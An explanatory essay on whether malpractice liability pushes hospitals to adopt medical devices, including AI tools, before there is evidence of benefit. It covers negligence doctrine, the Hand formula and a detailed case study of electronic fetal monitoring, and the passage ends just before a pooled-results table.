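# Can Liability Drive AI Adoption Ahead of the Evidence That It Helps?

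## How negligence law judges the use or non-use of a medical device

Medical malpractice law lets patients injured by careless treatment recover money from those responsible, and it also affects which devices doctors use. A hospital may adopt a new monitor, scanner or piece of software because it helps patients, because health insurers pay for it, or because other hospitals already have it. It may also do so because staff fear that a lawyer would use the device's absence against them. Liability-driven adoption means taking up a technology mainly to lower the risk or cost of being sued, whether or not it helps patients. Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage adoption, since a doctor who tries something new departs from ordinary practice and may have to defend that choice in court. Whether liability encourages or discourages adoption depends partly on a few rules of negligence law, here mostly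 American, and partly on what people accept as proof that a device works.

### What the patient must prove, and who pays

To win a malpractice claim, a patient must show that each of four elements is more likely true than not. The first is duty: the doctor owed the patient care, which is normally the case once treatment has begun. The second is breach, meaning that the treatment fell below the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician. The third is causation, meaning that the breach caused the injury. The fourth is harm, so a careless doctor is not liable if the patient was not hurt.

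Disputes over medical devices are mostly about breach and causation. A patient who sues because a doctor did not use a device must show that a competent doctor would have used it (breach) and that using it would probably have changed the outcome (causation). Causation can be harder to prove, because the course of an illness depends partly on chance and some injured patients would have fared just as badly with the device.

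If the patient wins, the doctor's malpractice insurer usually pays. A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, and often for that of independent doctors whom a patient reasonably believed worked for the hospital. It can also be liable for its own failings, such as poor vetting of the doctors it allows to practice there. It is less settled whether a hospital must vet its devices with similar care. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals thought such a duty possible but left its scope open.

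Manufacturers face product liability, under which a patient can recover for a defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning without proving carelessness. But courts have tended to see clinical software as advice to a doctor, who makes the decision, and have hesitated to treat it as a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court also held that federal law bars most state-law claims over the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the strictest review of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Few AI devices have gone through that review, so most of their makers lack this protection. Even so, the doctor and the hospital, who choose whether to use the tool, remain easier to sue.

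### Custom as the measure

In most negligence cases, common practice in a trade is only evidence of reasonable care. Medicine came to have a special rule, under which custom (what most clinicians in a field do) is the standard of care. According to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024), American courts held physicians to the same standard as everyone else at the start of the twentieth century, and the special rule developed as the profession's social standing rose. Its defenders argued that lay jurors are badly placed to condemn a method that practising doctors widely follow, and that doctors, unlike railways or merchants, can be trusted to put the patient's interest ahead of their own when they adopt a method.

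Under a strict version of the rule, nobody has to ask whether the customary method works. According to a Wisconsin decision quoted by Peters and affirmed by the state's Supreme Court in 2017, customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". A doctor without a new device is therefore safe from liability while few other doctors have it but exposed once most do, even if no new study of patients has been done in the meantime.

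Courts soften the rule with the "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" defence. A doctor who follows a method that a respectable minority of competent practitioners also follow is not negligent merely because most would have chosen differently. The defence can protect an early adopter of a device. It can also protect a doctor who declines a device that colleagues have adopted, as long as enough reputable colleagues have declined it too.

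It is unclear how many states still apply the custom rule. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected it by 2000 and nine others that had endorsed a "reasonable physician" test, together roughly 40 percent. Peters also cites a 2023 memorandum in which another adviser to the American Law Institute's malpractice project found that most states now use model jury instructions similar to the reasonable-physician test. Even where custom formally governs, judges often let experts testify that care was "acceptable" without any evidence of what most doctors do. Few experts could supply that evidence, which one physician-lawyer has suggested would require a national survey.

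Peters, who advised the drafters of the newer rule described below and strongly favours it, nonetheless makes a good case against custom. Judging doctors by custom threatens those who adopt a better method early and protects those who keep an obsolete one too long. University physicians have often told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use discredited practices than to abandon them. This implies that using a device can become customary without evidence and remain customary despite evidence against it.

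### Tugboats without radios and an eye test at 32

Courts have two well-known precedents for requiring more than customary practice, and the older is a shipping case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered whether the tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radio receivers. The crews had brought their own radios aboard, but these were broken. Other tows that had received a weather report took shelter, and a working radio would have let the tugs receive an evening forecast of worsening weather.

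Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tug owner. In the text of the opinion that Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper* for an economics course, Hand wrote that an entire trade can be too slow to take up "new and available devices", and that courts have the final word on what care requires. The facts made this an easy case, because an adequate radio set cost little, was reasonably reliable if kept up, and plainly protected the tow.

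The decision is less bold than its reputation. Hand found no general custom either way, since only one line supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. But according to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a brief for law students, one of the owner's witnesses testified that 90 percent of coastal tugs carried a radio. Both accounts may be right if most of those radios belonged to crew members. Regardless, the court was penalising an owner for not having radios when they were already common on coastal tugs. It did not need its famous sentence about a whole trade lagging behind to decide the case.

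The Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974) tested that sentence in medicine. Barbara Helling first saw two ophthalmologists for short sight in 1959 and returned repeatedly from 1963 with what they took to be trouble from contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until the damage is permanent. Helling was 32 and had lost essentially all peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. One defendant put the incidence of glaucoma in that group at about one in 25,000, compared with two to three percent in older patients.

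The jury found for the doctors and the Court of Appeals agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding as a matter of law that the doctors should have given the test, and ordered a new trial on damages alone. The majority relied on the test being simple, cheap and harmless and, in its view, certain to detect the disease. Three justices reached the same result for a different reason. Justice Utter thought it illogical for judges to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He preferred to impose liability without fault, so that the patient would not bear the loss.

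*Helling* is the strongest support in this area of law for the fear that a doctor can fully follow the profession's practice and still lose a lawsuit for omitting a test. But its conditions are narrow, and the court called the case unique. A device does not meet those conditions if it is expensive, hard to read or prone to false alarms, or if it finds a condition nobody can treat.

### Hand's formula

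Hand later put the general idea into algebra, in a case about another barge. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have raised the alarm, and nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

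B < P × L.

If a $50 test would prevent a $100,000 injury in one of every 1,000 patients, the burden of testing each patient (B) is $50 and the expected loss from not testing (P × L) is $100, so omitting the test is negligent.

If Helling's sight is valued at $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, then at one case in 25,000 patients the expected loss is $40 per patient. Routine testing is justified if it costs less than that, including the follow-up of false alarms. The Washington court did not do this calculation, but it stressed that the test was cheap and harmless, which supports the same conclusion.

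The example assumes that the test *averts* the injury. P × L should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If a machine makes no difference to patients' outcomes, P × L is zero, and leaving the machine off is not negligent however little it costs to use. A court that applied the formula strictly would therefore need evidence about outcomes, whereas the custom rule would require only evidence of what other doctors do. Hand did not rule out custom either, and his *Carroll Towing* opinion left open whether harbour practice should determine if an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

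### The 2024 restatement and the English rule

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" that summarise the law courts have made. State courts often follow them but are not bound to. In May 2024 its members approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2024). Section 5 defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in like circumstances (reprinted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). Customary practice is still relevant evidence, but a jury may find that it falls short of reasonable care.

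In practice the change may be modest for some time. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, welcome the shift towards evidence-based medicine but expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice. They also note that states may adopt the new standard at different times and to different degrees. The restatement gives weight to clinical guidelines but does not create a safe harbour, which would protect doctors from liability if they followed a named guideline.

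Section 5 also does not go as far as *Helling*. Its standard is what fellow professionals regard as competent, and in 1974 the experts on both sides thought it competent not to test a patient of 32, so Helling would probably have lost under it. The same standard could help a doctor who stops using a customary machine after trials have found no benefit, if respected colleagues would testify that this was competent care.

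English courts apply the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, even if another body of opinion disagrees. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge may reject the supporting opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis. The doctor still does not have to show that most colleagues would have done the same.

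### Three exposures from one tool

A medical device's liability risk can come from three different kinds of lawsuit. The eye-pressure test shows how they differ.

A doctor who never measures eye pressure risks a claim for *not using* the tool, which was Helling's claim. A doctor who measures it with a badly calibrated instrument, or on an eye unfit for the test, risks a claim for *using it badly*. A doctor who gets a high reading, decides it means nothing and sends the patient home risks a claim for *ignoring the result*.

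Buying the device removes the first exposure and creates the other two. It may also create evidence that a patient's lawyer can show a jury, such as a stored reading or a time-stamped alarm. A hospital that adopts a tool purely for legal protection is therefore betting that the claims it avoids would have cost more than the new ones it faces. That bet looks better when the tool is already customary and its results are easy to follow, and worse when few hospitals own the tool and its alarms are frequent and often wrong.

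Negligence law currently tends to favour established practice over AI advice. Courts seldom find negligence in care that meets the existing standard, so a doctor who disregards unusual advice from software and treats the patient in the accepted way has a good defence. However, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that the law will require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than a doctor's.

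### Three levels of evidence

The claim that a device "works" can mean three things, and they are a long way apart.

The lowest level is permission to sell. In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this process focuses on equivalence, not safety. Even a fuller review may address only a limited question. Thacker (1989) explained in *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice* that the FDA generally took "effectiveness" to mean that a product does what its manufacturer claims. For example, the agency would judge an anticoagulant by whether it prevents clotting, not by whether it prevents a second heart attack.

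The next factor is accuracy, meaning how often the device misses a problem (a false negative) and how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false positive). The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a pressure test caught every case of glaucoma and wrongly flagged 2 percent of healthy patients. At the rate given in *Helling*, testing 25,000 people under 40 would find one true case and raise about 500 false alarms, so almost every alarm would be wrong. The same test on 25,000 older people, 2.5 percent of whom have glaucoma, would find 625 true cases and raise about 490 false alarms.

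The highest level is proof that patients do better. An accurate alarm helps only if a clinician notices and acts on it, the treatment works, and the benefit outweighs the harm to people treated after false alarms. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to care with or without the device, then compare deaths, injuries and recoveries. Thacker ranked such trials above controlled studies without randomisation, followed by series of patients with no comparison group and, last, doctors' unaided recollections.

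Causation in a non-use claim calls for evidence about patient outcomes, since the patient argues that the device would have led to a better result. Yet Thacker noted that, drugs aside, researchers rarely ran randomised trials before a technology had spread, partly because such trials are expensive and hard to carry out. A claim over a new device may therefore reach court before a randomised trial has settled the point, and the jury then has to rely on expert witnesses who reason from the device's accuracy, its regulatory clearance and their own experience.

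## Why fear of a lawsuit can favour an unproven tool

Hospitals seldom buy a device for a single reason, so a definition of liability-driven adoption has to allow for mixed motives. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory agency of Congress, did this in its definition of defensive medicine. The definition, which *Patient safety assurance in the age of defensive medicine* reproduces, covers doctors who order tests or avoid patients "primarily (but not necessarily solely)" to reduce their exposure to liability. The word "mainly" does the same in the definition of liability-driven adoption. Adoption is liability-driven if the hospital would not have adopted the tool at about that time if nobody could have sued over its absence. A hospital that mentions lawsuits in its purchase request but would have bought the tool anyway does not count.

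### Other reasons to buy a device

Electronic fetal monitoring (EFM), the continuous machine recording of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour, could have spread for several other reasons. Hospitals could charge for it. In a 1975 survey that Thacker cites, 142 of the 344 hospitals that replied billed separately for monitoring, most often $25. It may also have saved work, because the monitor was easy to learn and replaced intermittent auscultation, in which a nurse listens to the baby's heart at set intervals. Obstetricians also believed the monitor could warn them of oxygen starvation during birth, which they saw as an important cause of newborn deaths. Nearly half of American births already involved a monitor when the first formal assessment appeared in 1979, so good evidence cannot explain the early purchases.

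When good evidence shows that a tool helps, fear of a lawsuit may do no harm. It can push a slow hospital to buy something useful sooner, much as the tugboat ruling sped up the adoption of radios. The worry is that a hospital will buy a tool out of fear when nobody knows whether it helps.

There is reason to doubt that fear of a lawsuit is often the main motive. Jacobson (2004), in *Medical Liability and the Culture of Technology*, reports that studies of why doctors take up new technology repeatedly name payment, quality of care and patients' preferences. In one survey, more than three-quarters of the doctors who removed gallbladders by keyhole surgery said they did so because patients fared better. Doctors would most like to give that answer, so such surveys are only modest evidence of motive. Rapid spread is not by itself evidence of fear either. *Implementation of innovative medical technologies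 in German inpatient care* followed 21 new technologies and found that, by the end of the period, hospitals were using most of them more than the evidence warranted, but payment, workload or enthusiasm could each explain that.

### The argument and its weak points

The case that fear of lawsuits can spread an unproven tool has five premises:

1. Patients sue over missed diagnoses more often than over needless tests.
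2. Jurors judge a decision knowing how it turned out.
3. A tool gives the defence something visible to point to.
4. Patients and insurers bear most of the cost of false positives.
5. Wide use becomes custom, and custom makes the tool hard to give up.

Claims files support the first premise. In *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions*, Jacobse, Rijkels-Otters and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,477 diagnostic claims against Dutch general practitioners and identified 261 in which the diagnosis was uncertain and the doctor had a real choice. Of these, 155 were about ordering tests. In 137 the patient complained that the doctor had left a test out, and in only 18 that a test was unnecessary or wrong. These are raw counts, and we cannot calculate the risk of either decision without knowing how many tests the doctors ordered and how many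 they declined.

Doctors can also miss a diagnosis when they already have the device they need. *Malpractice in Radiology* reports that US radiologists face 14.83 claims per 1,000 person-years for errors of diagnosis but only 0.41 for failing to recommend more imaging, so most of these claims concern images they already had. Radiologists usually do not choose which patients to scan, so the comparison is less informative about the doctors who do. Childbirth claims involve both kinds of failure. *Severe asphyxia due to delivery-related malpractice in Sweden 1990–2005*, a study of 472 compensation claims, lists among the main faults neglecting to watch the baby's condition and neglecting signs of oxygen starvation. Buying a monitor would address only the failure to watch the baby.

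Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, used Hand's formula to test whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates heard about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a possible $1 million flood, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Twenty-five students decided in advance, as a planning committee, and 6 chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, and 29 held the city negligent for not hiring one. The judge warned about half of the trial group against hindsight, but the warning made no difference.

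The students did not deliberate, were not told which side had to prove its case, and judged a flood rather than an illness. But clinicians show a similar tendency. *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography* describes an experiment in which 123 health professionals reviewed 42 fetal heart tracings and judged them more pessimistically once they knew what had happened to the baby. Jurors in a birth-injury case depend on expert witnesses who also know the outcome when they read the tracings.

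Real verdicts favour doctors more often than these experiments suggest. In an earlier review of malpractice trials by Peters, summarised in ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*, patients won 10 to 20 percent of trials when reviewing physicians thought the evidence of negligence was weak, 20 to 30 percent when they thought it was unclear, and only half when they thought it was strong. Patients would have won more often if jurors blamed doctors for every bad outcome. Considering the outcome is also not always a mistake, because a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision, as the essay *Hindsight Evidence* argues. Still, the evidence of negligence is likely to look unclear to reviewers when a doctor chose not to use an unproven device, and a doctor who loses about a quarter of such trials has reason to want protection from them.

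The most doubtful part of the argument is that the tool protects against lawsuits. A fetal monitor seems protective because it gives the hospital a continuous recording to show a jury, whereas a nurse who listened to the baby's heart has only her memory and a few notes. But LSU Law Center's *Fetal Monitors* explains that the recording can also help the patient's case. Handwritten notes contain a heart rate every 15 to 30 minutes, while the monitor records every brief irregularity, and the patient's lawyer can search the whole strip for one that looks ominous. Many patterns have no clear meaning during labour but seem important after a child is born injured. Staff may also start watching the strip instead of the mother.

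LSU Law Center's *Defensive Medicine* adds that patients care mainly about the outcome and how staff treated them. More thorough testing may therefore do little to stop an unhappy patient from suing.

Thacker reports a 1987 survey by the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists in which EFM featured in 46 percent of obstetric claims, more than any other characteristic. Thacker also reports that about 48 percent of US births in 1980 involved a monitor. If the births behind those claims date from around then, EFM was about as common in claims as in births, and the survey is no evidence that it either attracted or prevented lawsuits.

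The fourth premise, on the consequences of false positives, has better support. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more lower-risk patients with chest pain in states and years with higher malpractice claim rates, at an extra cost of $330 million among the patients studied. Doctors who admit patients to be safe bear neither that expense nor the risks patients face in hospital, including infections and further unnecessary treatment.

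Hospitals sometimes bear the cost, however. Thacker points out that a hospital that includes monitoring in one price for the whole birth has no financial reason to monitor and even a mild reason not to. A patient harmed by a needless intervention can also sue. Using EFM may not protect a doctor against a claim over a caesarean that went wrong if the caesarean would probably not have happened with listening at intervals. But judging by the Dutch claims, patients sue much less often over needless interventions than over something left undone. So this premise holds best where insurers pay for each test and admission.

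### Starting adoption and locking it in

The custom rule protects whatever most clinicians already do. The essay *Torts and Innovation* concludes that judging care by custom "taxes innovators" and subsidises those who copy conventional technology. Fear of liability can therefore discourage hospitals from buying a new device, then discourage them from going without it once its use is customary.

A new tool therefore normally needs something other than fear of a lawsuit, usually payment, convenience or belief, to spread until it looks customary. Lock-in comes afterwards, when the tool is so common that clinicians fear a lawsuit if they stop using it, even after trials find no benefit. Thacker similarly thought that concern about malpractice probably had a minor effect on the initial spread of EFM and perhaps a greater one on its continued use, but had no measurement of either effect.

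Lock-in also depends on what clinicians think the law requires, and they may be wrong. Thacker concluded from the legal literature that failing to use electronic fetal monitoring should not result in liability, yet many obstetricians used it because they feared it would. A supplier could create the same fear by persuading hospitals that a tool is already standard when most of them don't yet own it.

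The respectable-minority defence and the American Law Institute's new standard can protect doctors who keep using an older method, and *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, an article for ear, nose and throat surgeons, suggests that the new standard could reduce defensive medicine. But both depend on colleagues who would call the older method competent. Thacker notes that newly certified obstetricians were uncomfortable with intermittent auscultation because they had done so little of it in training. As fewer doctors learn to work without the machine, fewer can testify that doing so is competent.

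### An invented hospital

The following figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A hospital has four serious birth injuries a year, and half of them lead to claims. It pays on half of those claims, at an average of $2 million each, so its expected payments are 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $2 million a year. A supplier offers it a device for $200,000 a year. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about the device.

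| What the device does | Claims a year | Chance of paying each | Expected payments | Total with device cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 2 | 50% | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Prevents no injury, helps the defence | 2 | 30% | $1.2m | $1.4m |
| Prevents no injury, helps patients' lawyers | 2 | 70% | $2.8m | $3.0m |
| Prevents no injury, helps the defence, prompts one more claim | 3 | 30% | $1.8m | $2.0m |
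| Prevents one injury in four, does not affect the defence | 1.5 | 50% | $1.5m | $1.7m |

If the device helps the defence, the hospital comes out $600,000 ahead even though no baby is any safer. A device that prevented one serious injury every year but made no difference in court would save the hospital only half as much. To cover its cost, the purely defensive device only needs to lower the chance of paying from 50 to 45 percent, because with $4 million at stake across two claims, each percentage point is worth $40,000.

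If the device's record instead raises the chance of paying to 70 percent, owning it costs the hospital $1 million a year, and liability deters adoption. One extra claim each year would also cancel the gain from a stronger defence.

The table omits costs to anyone outside the hospital. If false alarms led to 60 needless caesareans at an extra $10,000 each, health insurers would pay $600,000, the same amount the hospital saves, and the mothers would have had unnecessary surgery. The table also assumes that the hospital pays its own claims. A hospital with malpractice insurance gains only if its premiums fall. Its doctors may still want the device, because insurance does not cover the time, stress and loss of reputation that a claim involves. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, cite data showing that the average physician spends about 11 percent of a forty-year career with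 a claim unresolved.

Galasso and Luo also give the general rule. In their model a doctor weighs a technology's benefit to the patient, *b*, against its liability risk, *r*, multiplied by the cost to the doctor of a dispute, *C*. The doctor prefers the new technology to the old one if

b(new) − b(old) > C × [r(new) − r(old)].

If the new tool carries less liability risk, the right-hand side is negative, and the doctor may switch even though patients do slightly worse. If it carries more risk, the doctor may refuse a tool that would help them. Raising *C* strengthens both effects, so it makes little sense to ask whether liability speeds or slows device adoption in general.

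The reversed version of the example resembles a real case. In *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, Miller and Tucker found that hospitals were one-third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after their states enacted rules making electronic records easier to use in court. The rules made the records more useful to patients' lawyers without making them better or worse for patients.

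### Showing that liability was the cause

Changes in state law come closest to isolating the effect of lawsuit fears on hospitals' adoption of a device, because they can change liability while leaving payment, workload and evidence alone. Galasso and Luo used state caps on court awards for pain and suffering and similar losses to study invention. Between 1985 and 2005, patenting of medical instruments was about 14 percent lower in states with these caps. The effect was strong in fields with frequent claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in dentistry and optics. Caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which suggests that a general slump in invention did not cause the difference.

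The study concludes that, on balance, liability had been raising demand for new devices. This is good evidence that doctors want some devices as protection against lawsuits, but the study measured patents rather than purchases, and it does not establish whether those devices also helped patients. A study of adoption could use the same design with hospital purchasing data. If liability affects adoption, uptake of a device should slow after a cap on damages, especially in the specialties that patients sue most, and should not change for equipment that never features in lawsuits.

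Surveys of doctors' fears are less convincing evidence. I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013) describes a study that scored doctors on five questions about defensive medicine and linked their answers to nearly 30,000 Medicare claims. More fearful doctors ordered more tests. But a doctor who worries about lawsuits may also worry about missing things generally, and so would order more tests even if nobody could sue. The researchers also compared fear with the number of malpractice claims in each state, which is a better measure of exposure to lawsuits because it does not depend on a doctor's temperament.

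Cost can also explain adoption that seems to be driven by liability. Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice law to require machine diagnosis once it is better than diagnosis by doctors, but they accept that price alone could bring about much the same result. If a hospital replaces staff with cheaper software and also lowers its legal risk, either benefit is reason enough to buy, so the purchase alone is not evidence of which one mattered.

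Testing for lock-in requires a comparison that begins after trials have found no benefit from the tool. If fear of lawsuits keeps doctors using it, use should fall faster where the law protects those who stop. If use falls equally slowly everywhere, billing, habit or lost skills are more likely explanations.

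## Electronic fetal monitoring

Electronic fetal monitoring is a useful test of whether lawsuits lead hospitals to adopt a device or keep them using it, because both its adoption and the trials that followed are documented. American hospitals bought monitors before anyone had run a randomised trial, and they kept using them after the trials found little benefit.

### What the machine records

A fetal monitor plots the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions as two lines on paper or a screen. The mother usually wears a belt that holds an ultrasound sensor and a pressure sensor against her abdomen. Once her waters have broken, staff can instead clip an electrode to the baby's scalp. Either way, she cannot easily walk about or change position.

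*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) describes what clinicians look for on the heart-rate tracing. A full-term baby's heart normally beats 110 to 160 times a minute. The rate wavers slightly from moment to moment and rises and falls for short periods. A fall that outlasts a contraction, called a late deceleration, can mean the baby is short of oxygen. A nurse using intermittent auscultation listens at least every 15 minutes for most of labour and every 5 minutes near the end. She can hear the basic rate but not the finer variation or the exact shape of a fall.

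### Why doctors expected it to prevent brain injury

Cerebral palsy is a permanent impairment of movement caused by damage to the developing brain. In 1862 the London surgeon William Little blamed it on the process of birth. Graham, Petersen and colleagues (2006), in *Intrapartum Electronic Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, trace how later researchers built on this idea. Edward Hon, a physician and engineer at Yale, invented the scalp electrode. Roberto Caldeyro-Barcia in Montevideo linked late decelerations to babies born in poor condition. In experiments on monkeys, partial oxygen starvation produced both late decelerations and brain damage resembling that of human cerebral palsy.

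Listening to the fetal heart looked inadequate. In a study of 24,863 labours, staff listened more often than most hospitals could manage, but the only reliable sign of trouble they found was an extreme slowing of the heart rate.

Each of these findings was reasonable, but nobody had shown that delivering a baby early because of a suspicious tracing would prevent the damage, and nobody knew how much cerebral palsy began during labour. Advocates filled these gaps with optimistic assumptions. Monitoring every labour could save 20,000 babies a year and halve the number injured, according to a 1969 estimate. A 1975 cost analysis assumed that half of the severe intellectual disability found in institutions was directly linked to delivery, though it acknowledged that no well-controlled study had proved the monitor's value. In later research, at most 10 to 20 percent of cerebral palsy in full-term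 babies was related to oxygen shortage in labour.

The early clinical evidence came from comparing births before and after hospitals bought monitors. At the University of Southern California, where Hon had moved, the proportion of monitored labours rose from 18 percent in 1970 to 74 percent in 1979, and deaths around birth fell from 18 to 11 per 1,000. But newborn intensive care, ultrasound and specialist care for difficult pregnancies were all improving in the same years. A randomised trial could have separated the monitor's effect from theirs, but reviewers rejected a large one proposed for the university's hospital because they thought it unethical to deny women the monitor.

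Some of the researchers also had a financial interest. According to Thacker, the National Institutes of Health gave the university almost $1 million in contracts to develop monitoring between 1971 and 1975. Thacker also reports that the manufacturer Corometrics funded research there and that the published papers did not acknowledge this funding. *The Ethics of Teaching Physicians Electronic Fetal Monitoring* adds that Hon and colleagues did not disclose their stake in the company that made the machines.

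### Why most alarms are false

The best-known estimate of the false-positive problem comes from a 1996 study led by the neurologist Karin Nelson, which Graham and colleagues summarise. The researchers compared the tracings of 78 full-term children who had developed moderate or severe cerebral palsy with those of 300 randomly chosen children who had not. Repeated late decelerations and reduced variation in the heart rate were both more common in the children with cerebral palsy. But 57 of the 78 had neither pattern, and the other 21 made up only 0.2 percent of all the babies in the population with such tracings, so the remaining 99.8 percent were false positives.

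The 21 children were 0.2 percent of the babies with one of these patterns, so performing a caesarean on every such baby would have meant about 10,000 operations. Some of the 21 were probably injured before labour began.

Electronic fetal monitoring raises many false alarms mainly because the injury it is meant to detect is rare. Cerebral palsy affects one or two in every 1,000 full-term babies, and if at most a fifth of those cases involve oxygen shortage in labour, there are between one and four such cases in every 10,000 babies. A monitor that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the other babies would still raise about 500 false alarms per 10,000 babies. The heart rate also changes for harmless reasons, such as the baby falling asleep or the mother taking an opiate for pain. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* notes that a normal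 tracing is a good sign that the baby has enough oxygen at that moment, but most abnormal patterns are poor evidence that it lacks oxygen.

The 99.8 percent figure overstates the monitor's errors in one respect, because an alarm counts as false whenever the child did not develop cerebral palsy. Some of those babies may have been short of oxygen but recovered, or were delivered in time to avoid injury.

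Doctors also disagree about what a tracing shows. In one study four obstetricians each read 50 tracings twice, two months apart, and all four gave the same assessment both times for only 22 percent of them. Defenders of the monitor, including the obstetrician Barry Schifrin, argued that Nelson's team had relied on old readings by a mixed group of practitioners and that readings based on newer knowledge would do better. Graham's group tested newer standard definitions on premature babies. Three specialists who did not know the outcomes read the last hour of tracings from 125 babies with damage to the brain's white matter and 121 without it, and found no difference between the groups. That result may not carry over to full-term babies, but it gives little reason to think better definitions would fix the test. Developers have since tried to remove the disagreement with software.

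### Use and evidence, year by year

Most of the adoption figures come from Thacker, and the 2002 figure from Graham and colleagues.

| Year | Use in the United States | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About 1,000 monitoring systems installed | None |
| 1976 | 278 of 279 hospital programmes training obstetricians use monitors | First results published |
| 1978–80 | 47% of births in upstate New York (1978); 47.7% of births nationally (1980) | Four trials, with little or no benefit |
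| 1986–87 | 75% of births in New York State (1986) | Nine trials, none finding significantly fewer deaths |
| 2002 | About 85% of births nationally | Pooled trials show fewer seizures and more caesareans, with no effect on deaths or cerebral palsy |

The rows measure different things. The 1976 survey counted any programme that used monitoring, even if it monitored only its riskiest labours. Still, in another survey that year, 77 percent of the doctors who replied thought every labour should be monitored. New York seems fairly representative of the country, since its 1978 rate almost matched the national rate in 1980.

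Leading hospitals had adopted the monitor by 1976, when the first trials were just appearing, so they could not have been ignoring trial results. Its use rose from about half of births to 85 percent later, as negative results accumulated. Fear of lawsuits is most plausible as an explanation for this later rise.

### Denver, Dublin and Dallas

The Denver trial, published in 1976, assigned 483 women with high-risk pregnancies to monitoring or to intermittent auscultation. Its lead investigator started it to persuade sceptical women and obstetricians that the monitor was valuable. Doctors performed caesareans on 16.5 percent of the monitored women and 6.8 percent of the others, and the babies did equally well in both groups. Critics alleged that the monitored group included more of the riskiest patients. The investigators thought they would not have performed 2 of the 18 caesareans done for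 suspected distress if they had known what they later learned about heart-rate patterns.

A trial of that size could not detect a difference in baby deaths, because they are so rare. In 1979 one advocate argued that the four available trials were grossly too small, and preferred ten non-randomised studies that suggested large benefits. The complaint about size was fair, but non-randomised studies could not fix the problem.

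The Dublin trial of 1981 to 1983 provided better evidence, with 12,964 women. Caesarean rates were almost equal, at 2.4 percent with electronic monitoring and 2.2 percent when nurses listened to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, and 14 babies died in each group. Seizures in newborns were about twice as common in the second group. Doctors feared such seizures as a sign of brain injury, so monitoring seemed to have the benefit that its advocates had promised. The researchers then followed the survivors of those seizures to the age of four. Three of the nine children from the monitored group had cerebral palsy, as did three of the 21 from the other group, so the extra seizures had not led to extra cases.

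A trial in Dallas compared hospital policies of monitoring every woman and monitoring only selected women, across 34,995 pregnancies. Thacker reports no measurable benefit from selective monitoring and left the trial out of his pooled results because it did not compare the monitor directly with listening, but Alfirevic and colleagues included 14,618 of its women, all at low risk. Only 0.04 percent of the babies in the trial's comparison group had seizures, against 0.4 percent in Dublin, so monitoring could prevent very few.

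A smaller trial, based in Seattle, followed 189 very premature babies. Cerebral palsy is far more common in such babies, so a benefit from monitoring should have been easiest to detect in them. Instead, 20 percent of the monitored children developed cerebral palsy, compared with 8 percent of the others. Alfirevic and colleagues think this difference may have been due to chance, since deaths, seizures and caesareans were almost equally common in the two groups.

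### The pooled results

Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials, covers 13 trials and more than 37,000 women. It updates earlier versions, but a search in November 2016 found no new trials. The table compares the results of continuous monitoring with those of intermittent auscultation. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and an interval that includes 1 means that chance could explain the result.

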